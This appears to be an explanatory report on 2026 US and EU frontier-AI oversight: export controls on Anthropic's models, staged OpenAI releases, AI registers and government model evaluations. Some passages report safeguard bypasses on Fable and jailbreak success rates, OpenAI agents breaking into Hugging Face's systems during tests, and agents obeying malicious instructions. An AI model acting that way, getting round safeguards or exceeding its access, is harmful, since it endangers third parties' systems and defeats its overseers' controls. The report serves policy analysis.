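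The legal basis was doubtful. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable users receive answers to their questions, but not the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or its source code. Commerce could argue that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing, because the same regulations do not treat compiled software as a deemed export even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied its ban to foreigners from all countries.

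Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government's legal case, although he wrote before the letter became public. He thought export law clearly covered model weights and might cover dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, but he doubted it covered ordinary remote use of a model. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the directive in court on June 23.

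The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and make a usable cyber weapon. He said officials imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find too.

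Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the demonstration. But both accounts imply that cooperating with the government before a release does not protect a company afterwards. Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards.

On June 26, Commerce let Anthropic restore access for vetted partners. It dropped the licence requirement on June 30, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the intervening weeks were spent working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

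### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, two White House offices, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on June 25. OpenAI agreed. The next day it opened a preview to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

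OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, writing that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. But it also told Fortune that it sent officials names and they gave feedback, and *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers had to be cleared before they could use the model. OpenAI added that this sort of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from many people, including those who defend computer systems.

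CAISI, as the testing centre was then called, ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026), and the company announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company.

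All of this happened a month before the framework was finished, so it is uncertain whether GPT-5.6 was ever formally a covered frontier model. OpenAI had judged that the model fell short of "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its own safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself.

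GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, did reach that level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has published this description of its top category, while the government keeps its threshold secret.

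The government reviewed Astra before the launch. The main public source for this is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the review a "productive process" and noted that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." His remarks do not show how Astra scored or whether the NSA designated it.

The withheld emails about trusted partners run from June 25, the day reporters learned of the request about GPT-5.6, to September 17, two weeks after Astra's launch. The dates are a small clue, but they would fit GPT-5.6, Astra or Mythos 5, which Anthropic was allowed to offer to vetted partners from June 26.

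### Is this licensing?

Critics from different political camps say that the United States now effectively licenses advanced AI. Adam Conner makes the case at greatest length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. He sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, calls the system an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

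The White House's denial accurately describes Trump's order, because section 3 does not require developers to get permission. The president could not have created such a requirement with this order anyway. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that mandatory licensing would need either a new law from Congress or an existing statutory power, and the order invokes no such power.

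The export controls are harder to reconcile with the denial, because an "is informed" letter literally imposes a licence requirement. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two best models, and in practice it could not offer them freely to Americans either. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to take the models away from everyone. It cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

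The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear. Nobody has identified a law that would have stopped OpenAI from launching on June 26, and the company called its choice voluntary. But it made that choice two weeks after its main competitor refused a government request and lost its best products. HSF Kramer, a law firm that advises businesses on these rules, warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for developers to stay out of the nominally voluntary framework.

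The best test would be a developer that declined a review, released a very capable closed model and suffered no consequences. The closest case is Anthropic's, and the company did face consequences. But this is a single, unusual case, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over its refusal to let the military use its models without restrictions. Officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. They may have been punishing Anthropic and would have tolerated the same refusal from another developer. That would weaken the charge of licensing and strengthen the charge of favouritism.

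Some people who use the word "licensing" do not oppose the idea. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he worries that nobody can check. He gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and turning down its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the order contains no criteria for choosing partners that would rule it out, and the framework that might contain them is unpublished.

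*Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, takes the opposite view of the June events. It praises the order and the export controls as proof that the government takes the risks seriously. It expects officials to need such powers again, but argues that these powers do not go far enough.

### Models the framework misses

Open-weight models are the largest group outside the framework. According to people briefed on it, the text states that nothing in it should restrict these models after their release. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a review before release would arguably matter more for an open model than for a closed one. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, thinks the exemption could help Chinese companies.

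The usual explanation is that the framework was never meant for Chinese models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer describes it as a way for developers to cooperate with the government before release, and a Chinese laboratory has no reason to do so. The administration has considered other tools for Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an official advisory against using them. The explanation is a good one for China, but it does not explain why the framework should leave out an American company with a powerful open model, which might well cooperate if asked.

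American developers of open models are unsure whether they want to be included. If excluded, they avoid a review that could delay a release by weeks. But Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights also don't know whether they could submit a model.

A second gap is models that a company uses only internally. Developers typically use a new model for their own research and engineering well before they release it. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The export controls did not cover them either. Commerce's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so foreign employees who lost access to those models could have kept using a better successor. Some reports suggest that Anthropic finished training one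 in late June.

The institute proposes three remedies:

- Officials could interpret the existing framework to cover any model that matches or beats the developer's previous best on the classified benchmark, whether or not the company plans to release it.
- The president could require leading companies to give the government access to such models.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their undisclosed models can do and how much computing power they devote to them.

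The first remedy is the easiest, since the order already mentions models "under development". But it would reverse the advice officials reportedly gave companies in August, which was to submit models that were nearly ready for release. A test of an early version may not predict how the finished model behaves, but waiting means that officials see a model at the end of the period in which only the company's staff can use it. The second remedy would probably need a law from Congress, for the same reason mandatory licensing would.

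The reported limits on employees' access would narrow this gap a little, but only after a company submits a model, and for at most 30 days. Companies also have their own safeguards. OpenAI encrypted Astra's files, monitored everything the model did with tools, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. These precautions are substantial, but they are voluntary and OpenAI could change them. It had tightened its controls after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests involving an unreleased model.

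Because the terms are undefined, a company with a fairly strong model cannot tell in advance whether the framework applies to it unless officials choose to tell it. In its July briefing, the Congressional Research Service warned that there could be gaps in coverage if the criteria are narrow, the review is too short to find the risks, or a major developer refuses to take part. A good benchmark can serve in place of a definition. If the NSA can measure how well a model attacks computer systems, the meaning of "state-of-the-art" matters less, but this only helps developers who get to see the results.

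A model can also change after officials have tested it. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that officials should use any threshold, published or classified, as a first screen and combine it with incident reports, a power to update the criteria, and checks for significant changes made after the main training. The order requires officials to "maintain" the benchmark, which presumably means updating it. It does not require them to test a covered model again or to reconsider one that fell just below the threshold.

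On October 13, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable before its release.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn, the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, a one-page accord on safety standards that Trump called "morally binding". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI met him at the White House and signed it. On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's work on AI and its dealings with the industry and the public. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads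 it with three other officials. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

To designate a model under the order, officials assess whether it is good enough at hacking to be dangerous in the wrong hands. The accord instead addresses whether models behave as intended, which the companies promise to check through internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they also promised to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

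On December 3, members of the task force met the companies to set dates, and CNA published them. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will put internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board should meet to review its compliance. None of these milestones concerns the classified benchmark, the threshold or the choice of trusted partners.

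The framework seems to miss undisclosed models. The accord could still fill part of this gap, because an auditor who monitors a company's models may see ones that the company has not released. But the auditor would work for the company, and the reported terms do not require the auditor to tell the NSA about a model that might qualify as covered.

Clayton, who heads the new task force, could influence which models are covered in practice, because as director of national intelligence he oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and so ranks above the official who decides. The order gives him no part in that decision, and the announcement of the task force did not change who makes it.

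## Which official AI registers and lists are public, and which are closed?

Published rules show how officials rank AI systems, but only registers and lists show which systems, models or companies they have put in a category. Most government registers of AI systems are open to the public, though they omit defence and intelligence work. The EU will also hide entries on policing, migration and border control. Governments publish their lists of restricted companies and products too, because those lists would have little effect if nobody could read them.

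| Register or list | Contents | Readers | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk database (due in late 2027) | High-risk systems, exempted systems and public bodies' uses | Anyone, except for a closed section | Military and national security systems; private companies' uses |
| EU systemic-risk list (apparently unpublished) | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Anyone, once it appears | Trade secrets |
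| US use-case inventories | Federal agencies' uses of AI | Anyone | Defence, intelligence and national security systems; uses that agencies consider unreleasable |
| UK transparency records | Tools that influence decisions about people or deal with them directly | Anyone | Exempt tools and sensitive details |
| Canadian impact assessments | Questionnaire results for systems that help make decisions about clients | Anyone | National security systems; AI with no part in such decisions |
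| US Entity List | Organisations that need a licence to receive American goods | Anyone | Most of the evidence |
| Bans on DeepSeek | A named company's products | Anyone | Most of the evidence |

### The EU database and its closed section

A provider must register itself and its system in an EU database before selling the system for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III. Under the amended text of the AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 49* page, the same duty applies to a provider that has decided its system qualifies for an exception. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems. Private companies don't have to, so a job applicant could look up a hiring tool in the database but not find out which companies use it.

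AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys is not listed in the EU database. Providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure register them at national level instead, and Article 49 does not require the national registers to be public. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, when a provider registers a test of a system in real-world conditions, only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can read the entry, unless the provider agrees to publish it.

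The closed section covers high-risk systems, including biometric ones, used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems can read it. Its entries also contain less information than public ones. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists the possible fields, and *Annex II* by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, marks the fields that entries for police and border systems can omit.

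| Information | Public entry | Closed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, and the system's name, purpose and status | Yes | Yes |
| EU countries where the system is available | Yes | Yes |
| The data it uses and how it works | Yes | No |
| Certificate and declaration that it meets the rules | Yes | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No |
| Summaries of a public body's impact assessments | Yes | No |

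The tool that scores arriving travellers, for example, would go in the closed section. Supervisors could see there who made it, what it was for and which agency used it, but not what data it relied on or what the agency had concluded about its effects on people's rights. They can demand documents from the provider, but the database would give them little help in choosing which systems to investigate.

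The gap is wider for police and border systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk tier. A provider must state which exception applies in a public entry for an exempted system but not in a closed one, so a supervisor who reads a closed entry knows only that the provider has claimed an exception.

Public entries for exempted systems have also become less informative. The 2026 amendments deleted the fields for a short summary of the provider's reasons and for the countries where the system was available. A reader will be able to see that a company thinks its tool performs a narrow procedural task, but not why. The Commission had proposed abolishing the entries. *AI Omnibus deal*, a statement by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes the decision to keep them but objects that providers will have to upload less.

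The AI Act does not cover military and national security systems, so they will not appear even in the closed section. A police force would have to register its use of face-matching software, but an intelligence service using the same software only for national security would not.

Nobody can consult the EU's database of high-risk AI systems yet. *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, July 2026) reported that the Commission would set it up only in the second half of 2027. Henning also noted that the amendments postponed the main high-risk rules but not the separate article on registration. That could mean companies have had to register since August 2, 2026. If so, they can't comply, because there is no working database.

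A test version of the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* front page is online, but it lists no systems so far. According to the page, the database will provide "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", apart from some security-relevant systems. That overstates its coverage, because even the finished database will not cover most low-risk systems or private companies' uses. It will presumably also lack many older systems, since those already on the market when the rules begin are mostly exempt. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warns that the delay gives companies an incentive to sell their riskiest systems early. Doing so would also keep those systems off the register.

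### The missing list of systemic-risk models

The European Commission must publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, it must respect intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information when it does so. Providers of these models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission does not appear to have published the list.

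The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (July 31, 2026) describes the duties of systemic-risk providers, the new complaint and whistleblower tools, and a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content. It does not mention a list of models, though it would have been a natural place to announce one.

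Outsiders can guess some of the companies with models in the systemic-risk tier. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models has a safety and security chapter that is relevant only to providers of such models, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI signed only that chapter. But a signature does not show which of a company's models are in the tier. The models in the tier could also change, because the threshold of 10^25 operations is under review, according to the same page.

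The Commission can reasonably leave a model off the list for a while to protect confidentiality, because the provider may tell it about the model well before the public knows that it exists. Listing a model that a company already sells seems less likely to harm the company.

The Commission has also withheld some details of its enforcement. On August 29 the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, some about safety and security and others about training data and copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the companies that received the safety requests. The Swiss news report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) says that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies asked for information.

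The Commission is much more open under the Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It announces each designation by name and has designated 28 services, according to The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026). ChatGPT joined them as a search engine because it can search the web to answer questions. Europeans can therefore confirm that ChatGPT is designated a very large search engine, but they can't look up whether the model behind it is officially classified as posing systemic risk.

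### The American inventories

US agencies must list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish the results. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) page attributes this duty to the AI in Government Act of 2020 and memorandum M-25-21, which also defines high-impact uses. In April 2026 OMB, the White House budget office, released the combined inventory for 2025. It contained 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half, 1,818, were in use or on trial. The rest were at other stages, so the inventory can reveal some systems before an agency begins to use them.

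Sources differ on how much the inventory has grown since 2024. GovExec reports that the number of uses rose 105% from 1,757. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, an analysis by the think tank Brookings, puts the increase at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of around 2,140. The two apparently started from different versions of the 2024 inventory.

Some of the increase may also reflect better reporting. NASA listed 425 uses, up from about 18 the year before. It accounts for roughly a fifth of the total growth since 2024, if the lower starting figure is right. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that the growth probably came from both new uses and better reporting, and also from NASA.

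The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to compile an AI inventory, and other agencies can omit their national security systems. On its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* page, OMB instructs agencies to post "all publicly releasable use cases" and explains that it builds the combined version from what they post. The total of 3,611 therefore excludes anything an agency decided not to release, and OMB's headline figures don't show how many uses agencies withheld.

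Even the published entries have weaknesses. Agencies report on themselves, and Brookings found that some offices are unsure what to include or how much detail to give. Some agencies' entries lack a permanent identifier, which makes it hard to track a system from year to year. The inventories also omit AI that the government used through DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. FedScoop found that agencies vary widely in how many high-impact uses they disclose. Some may do riskier work, but an agency can also shorten its list by interpreting "high-impact" narrowly.

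Still, the American inventory reveals more about AI used in border control and immigration than the EU's database will. The Department of Homeland Security's public inventory has included tools used by its border and immigration agencies. An American agency that used the traveller-scoring tool would normally have to list it publicly, unless it was part of a national security system or the agency decided it could not be released. The EU will keep every such tool in the closed section, even if a short description would not help anyone evade it.

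### What NSPM-11 did to the internal inventories

Until 2026, American national security agencies had to keep their own annual inventory of high-impact AI uses, which stayed inside the government. The requirement came from the framework that accompanied President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024. The framework also banned some uses, identified the high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum safeguards, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, an article by EPIC, an American privacy group.

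On June 5, 2026, three days after he signed the order on covered frontier models, Trump replaced Biden's NSM-25. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", including the framework that required the inventory. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". But NSM-25, which the AGORA database reproduces as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, also urged the government to adopt AI with "responsible speed".

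Agencies may again have to inventory the AI in their national security systems. NSPM-11 gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these systems, 90 days to write a new policy on how agencies govern that AI, so the policy was due on September 3. It must include reporting requirements and should follow the civilian rules in M-25-21 as far as is appropriate. Those rules require an inventory, so the new policy could easily require one too.

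EPIC's main complaint is that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect civil liberties but provides no framework for doing so. That was true when Trump signed the memorandum, though the new policy might supply some of what is missing. Outsiders may never find out whether it does, because NSPM-11 mentions publication for security guidance and testing methods but not for this policy. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same date as the policy.

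The earlier inventory was closed to the public, so its loss affects inspectors general and congressional committees with security clearances. When an agency has to keep an inventory, they can ask for it. Otherwise, they need to know which systems to ask about or persuade the agency to compile a list.

NSPM-11 also creates a different kind of closed record. Where the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, for example by keeping the power to disable an AI system that the military depends on. An agency head can grant a company an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish the companies' names.

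### British and Canadian records

The UK's main register is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is mandatory for central government. Each record has a plain summary for the general public and a more technical account for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* page. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly.

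The British government promised to publish a record of every such tool that its departments had identified by March 2025. It had done so by the end of the year, with 125 records published in all, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The promise did not cover the many public bodies attached to departments. The British total is much smaller than the American one, but American agencies also list internal tools and projects not yet in use, so the difference does not show that the British government uses less AI.

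The standard's policy on scope and exemptions was last updated in December 2024, according to Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* (2025). The exemptions broadly follow the UK's freedom of information law, which protects national security and law enforcement, among other interests. The guidance also describes how to protect sensitive information within a record, so a department can publish a record of a fraud-detection tool but omit the signals that would help fraudsters avoid it. The EU's closed section, by contrast, hides the whole entry.

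Canadian departments must publish the final results of their algorithmic impact assessments, normally on the government's open data portal. The results include the scores and many of the answers behind them, so a reader can see why a system was rated Level I or Level III. Few of the other registers include this much detail about how a system was ranked.

Canada publishes assessments for only a small share of its AI. When the Treasury Board issued its directive on automated decisions in 2019, it excluded national security systems. The directive's publication requirement also doesn't cover AI that plays no part in an administrative decision about a client, such as a translation tool for staff. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario published a register of about 300 automated tools in the Canadian government, while departments had published fewer than 20 assessments.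 The directive's limited scope explains some of the difference, but outsiders could not easily tell which departments had no duty to publish and which had neglected it. In November 2025, the government launched a broader register with more than 400 systems.

Redden's project is one of several registers compiled outside government. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a survey by GPAI, an international AI partnership, found registers compiled by universities, civil society groups and private organisations as well as by governments. Arriagada and Garrido's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) examined the British records alongside Chile's register, which a university runs, and Public Sector Tech Watch, an EU collection of examples of AI in government. Registers from outside government can reveal gaps in official ones, but their compilers rely on whatever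 documents they can find.

### Lists of restricted companies and products

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names companies, research institutes and other organisations, mostly foreign, that exporters need a licence to supply with certain American goods or technology. The department publishes each addition in the Federal Register with the organisation's name, aliases and addresses. A secret list would hardly work, because exporters need to know which organisations are on it to comply.

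The Commerce Department publishes the names on its Entity List but much less about its reasons for listing them. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, saying the company's research helped to modernise China's military. The notice did not include the evidence for this, and Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The listing restricts what the company, now known as Z.ai, can buy from American suppliers. The department's testing centre has also publicly assessed the capabilities of one of the company's models, GLM-5.2.

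Governments make bans on AI products public because officials need to know which products to avoid. In February 2025, Australia ordered its government agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from their systems and devices. A few days earlier, Texas had banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices. Thousands of officials had to obey these bans, and many private companies probably paid attention to them too. If a government had quietly warned only its technology staff, the news would soon have spread, and anyone who missed the warning could have kept using the app.

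Commerce issued both the June letter to Anthropic and the Entity List under the same export regulations. It could send the letter confidentially because only one company had to obey it, whereas any American exporter might receive an order from a company on the Entity List. The government can also run that programme without a public list, because it can contact each trusted partner and each developer of a covered frontier model directly.

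The law requires the Commission to publish the EU's systemic-risk list. The list's absence may be partly because enforcement does not depend on it. Each provider knows how much computing power it used, and the AI Office can write to the company directly. Researchers, journalists and businesses that build on the models would gain from the list, but the Commission can do its work without them. Digital Services Act designations have more outside users. For example, researchers can apply for data from very large platforms, so they need to know which platforms are designated.

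Registers of AI systems also exist mainly for outsiders. A border agency's tool works equally well whether or not it is listed, and nobody inside the agency is likely to notice a missing entry. Officials therefore have little reason to publish entries quickly or in detail, which is consistent with the EU's delay and the uneven American entries. The UK met its target after the government set a deadline and defined which tools counted.

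Governments usually exclude whole agencies or kinds of work from public registers instead of judging whether each entry would cause harm. This is simpler to administer and protects systems whose existence is itself sensitive. But it also hides routine software at intelligence agencies, and in the EU it will hide nearly everything in policing and border control, where people often can't refuse to deal with the system.

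## What do governments publish about the models they test?

CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both test advanced AI models. They publish some of their findings but have shared many only with other officials and the companies concerned. Since June 2026, CAISI seems to have published only two assessments, both of Chinese models, while AISI has kept reporting on American ones.

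### The 2025 report on DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models shows what a public assessment can contain. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on September 30, 2025, the centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. These were the main results:

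- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.
- One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.
- Agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, were 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions if they ran on DeepSeek's most secure model than if they ran on a leading American one.
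- When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. Under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI was to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this one as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's later findings did not always favour American companies. In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, but found it more cost-efficient than the most competitive American alternative on five of seven benchmarks.

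CAISI named all seven models in the 2025 evaluation and described how they compared. It did not publish the contents of its private benchmarks, some of which it built with universities and other federal agencies. Outsiders could repeat only the public tests and had to trust CAISI about the private ones.

Private tests can catch things that public ones miss, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, ranked the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

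CAISI also discloses more about some private tests than others. In the GLM-5.2 report, it said its cyber safeguards test had 30 requests and listed the kinds of attack they covered. For the biology test, it disclosed only that the questions were sensitive and that it scored whether models answered and how detailed the answers were, not whether the answers were correct.

### The removed notice and the June instruction

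In May 2026, within a week after CAISI announced testing agreements with three AI developers, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the department gave no explanation. The removal did not make the text secret, because it had also gone out in an email bulletin.

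The next restriction affected the assessments themselves. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a June 9 *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources. The story reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

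The reported reason was that the government needed a pause while it implemented Executive Order 14409. Officials were also increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said numerous agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, but the comment Gizmodo quotes does not directly address the instruction.

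This reason would explain a short pause better than a long one. A White House official said the framework was ready by the order's August deadline. The government could argue that implementation continues as long as it uses the benchmark, but then the pause has no obvious end. Rivalry between offices may also have contributed. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the *Journal* called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

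### How much had CAISI published?

Some accounts of the halt exaggerate what the public lost. In the announcement that Commerce took down, CAISI wrote that it had "completed" more than 40 evaluations, but didn't say it had published them all. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that the centre had already published more than 40.

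Far fewer published reports are easy to identify. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart publicly evaluated an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, and AISI lists both evaluations among its publications. Later reports covered DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. Most of the 40 evaluations had probably never been published, so the June instruction stopped a fairly small flow of reports.

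### Two Chinese models after the halt

The instruction did not stop publication completely. On July 17, CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, which it had finished nine days earlier. On July 23, CAISI and the British institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

NIST, CAISI's parent body, posted the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on its own website. The British institute also announced the findings, but the American halt had not left publication to Britain alone.

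Officials most likely let CAISI keep publishing on Chinese models, as the AI Action Plan had directed. These reports also reveal little about what American developers are about to release. But the text of the June instruction is not public, so officials may instead have approved the two reports individually.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to let anyone download its weights by July 27. The assessment came out shortly before the weights were due. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

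The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The test used a simulated network with no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

The GLM-5.2 report also includes results for American models, which CAISI used for comparison. The table shows percentage scores on four of the nine capability benchmarks. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests to measure the most the models could do.

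| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software; public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles; public) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs; public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

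The American government still publishes some scores for American models, but only to show how far a Chinese model lags behind them. These scores do not reveal which models the NSA has designated. If the threshold for a covered frontier model were 50%, only Mythos Preview would pass on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 would also pass on CTF-Archive. Someone who knew the threshold would still need to know which tasks were in the classified benchmark to work out which models had passed.

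### The centre's position by November

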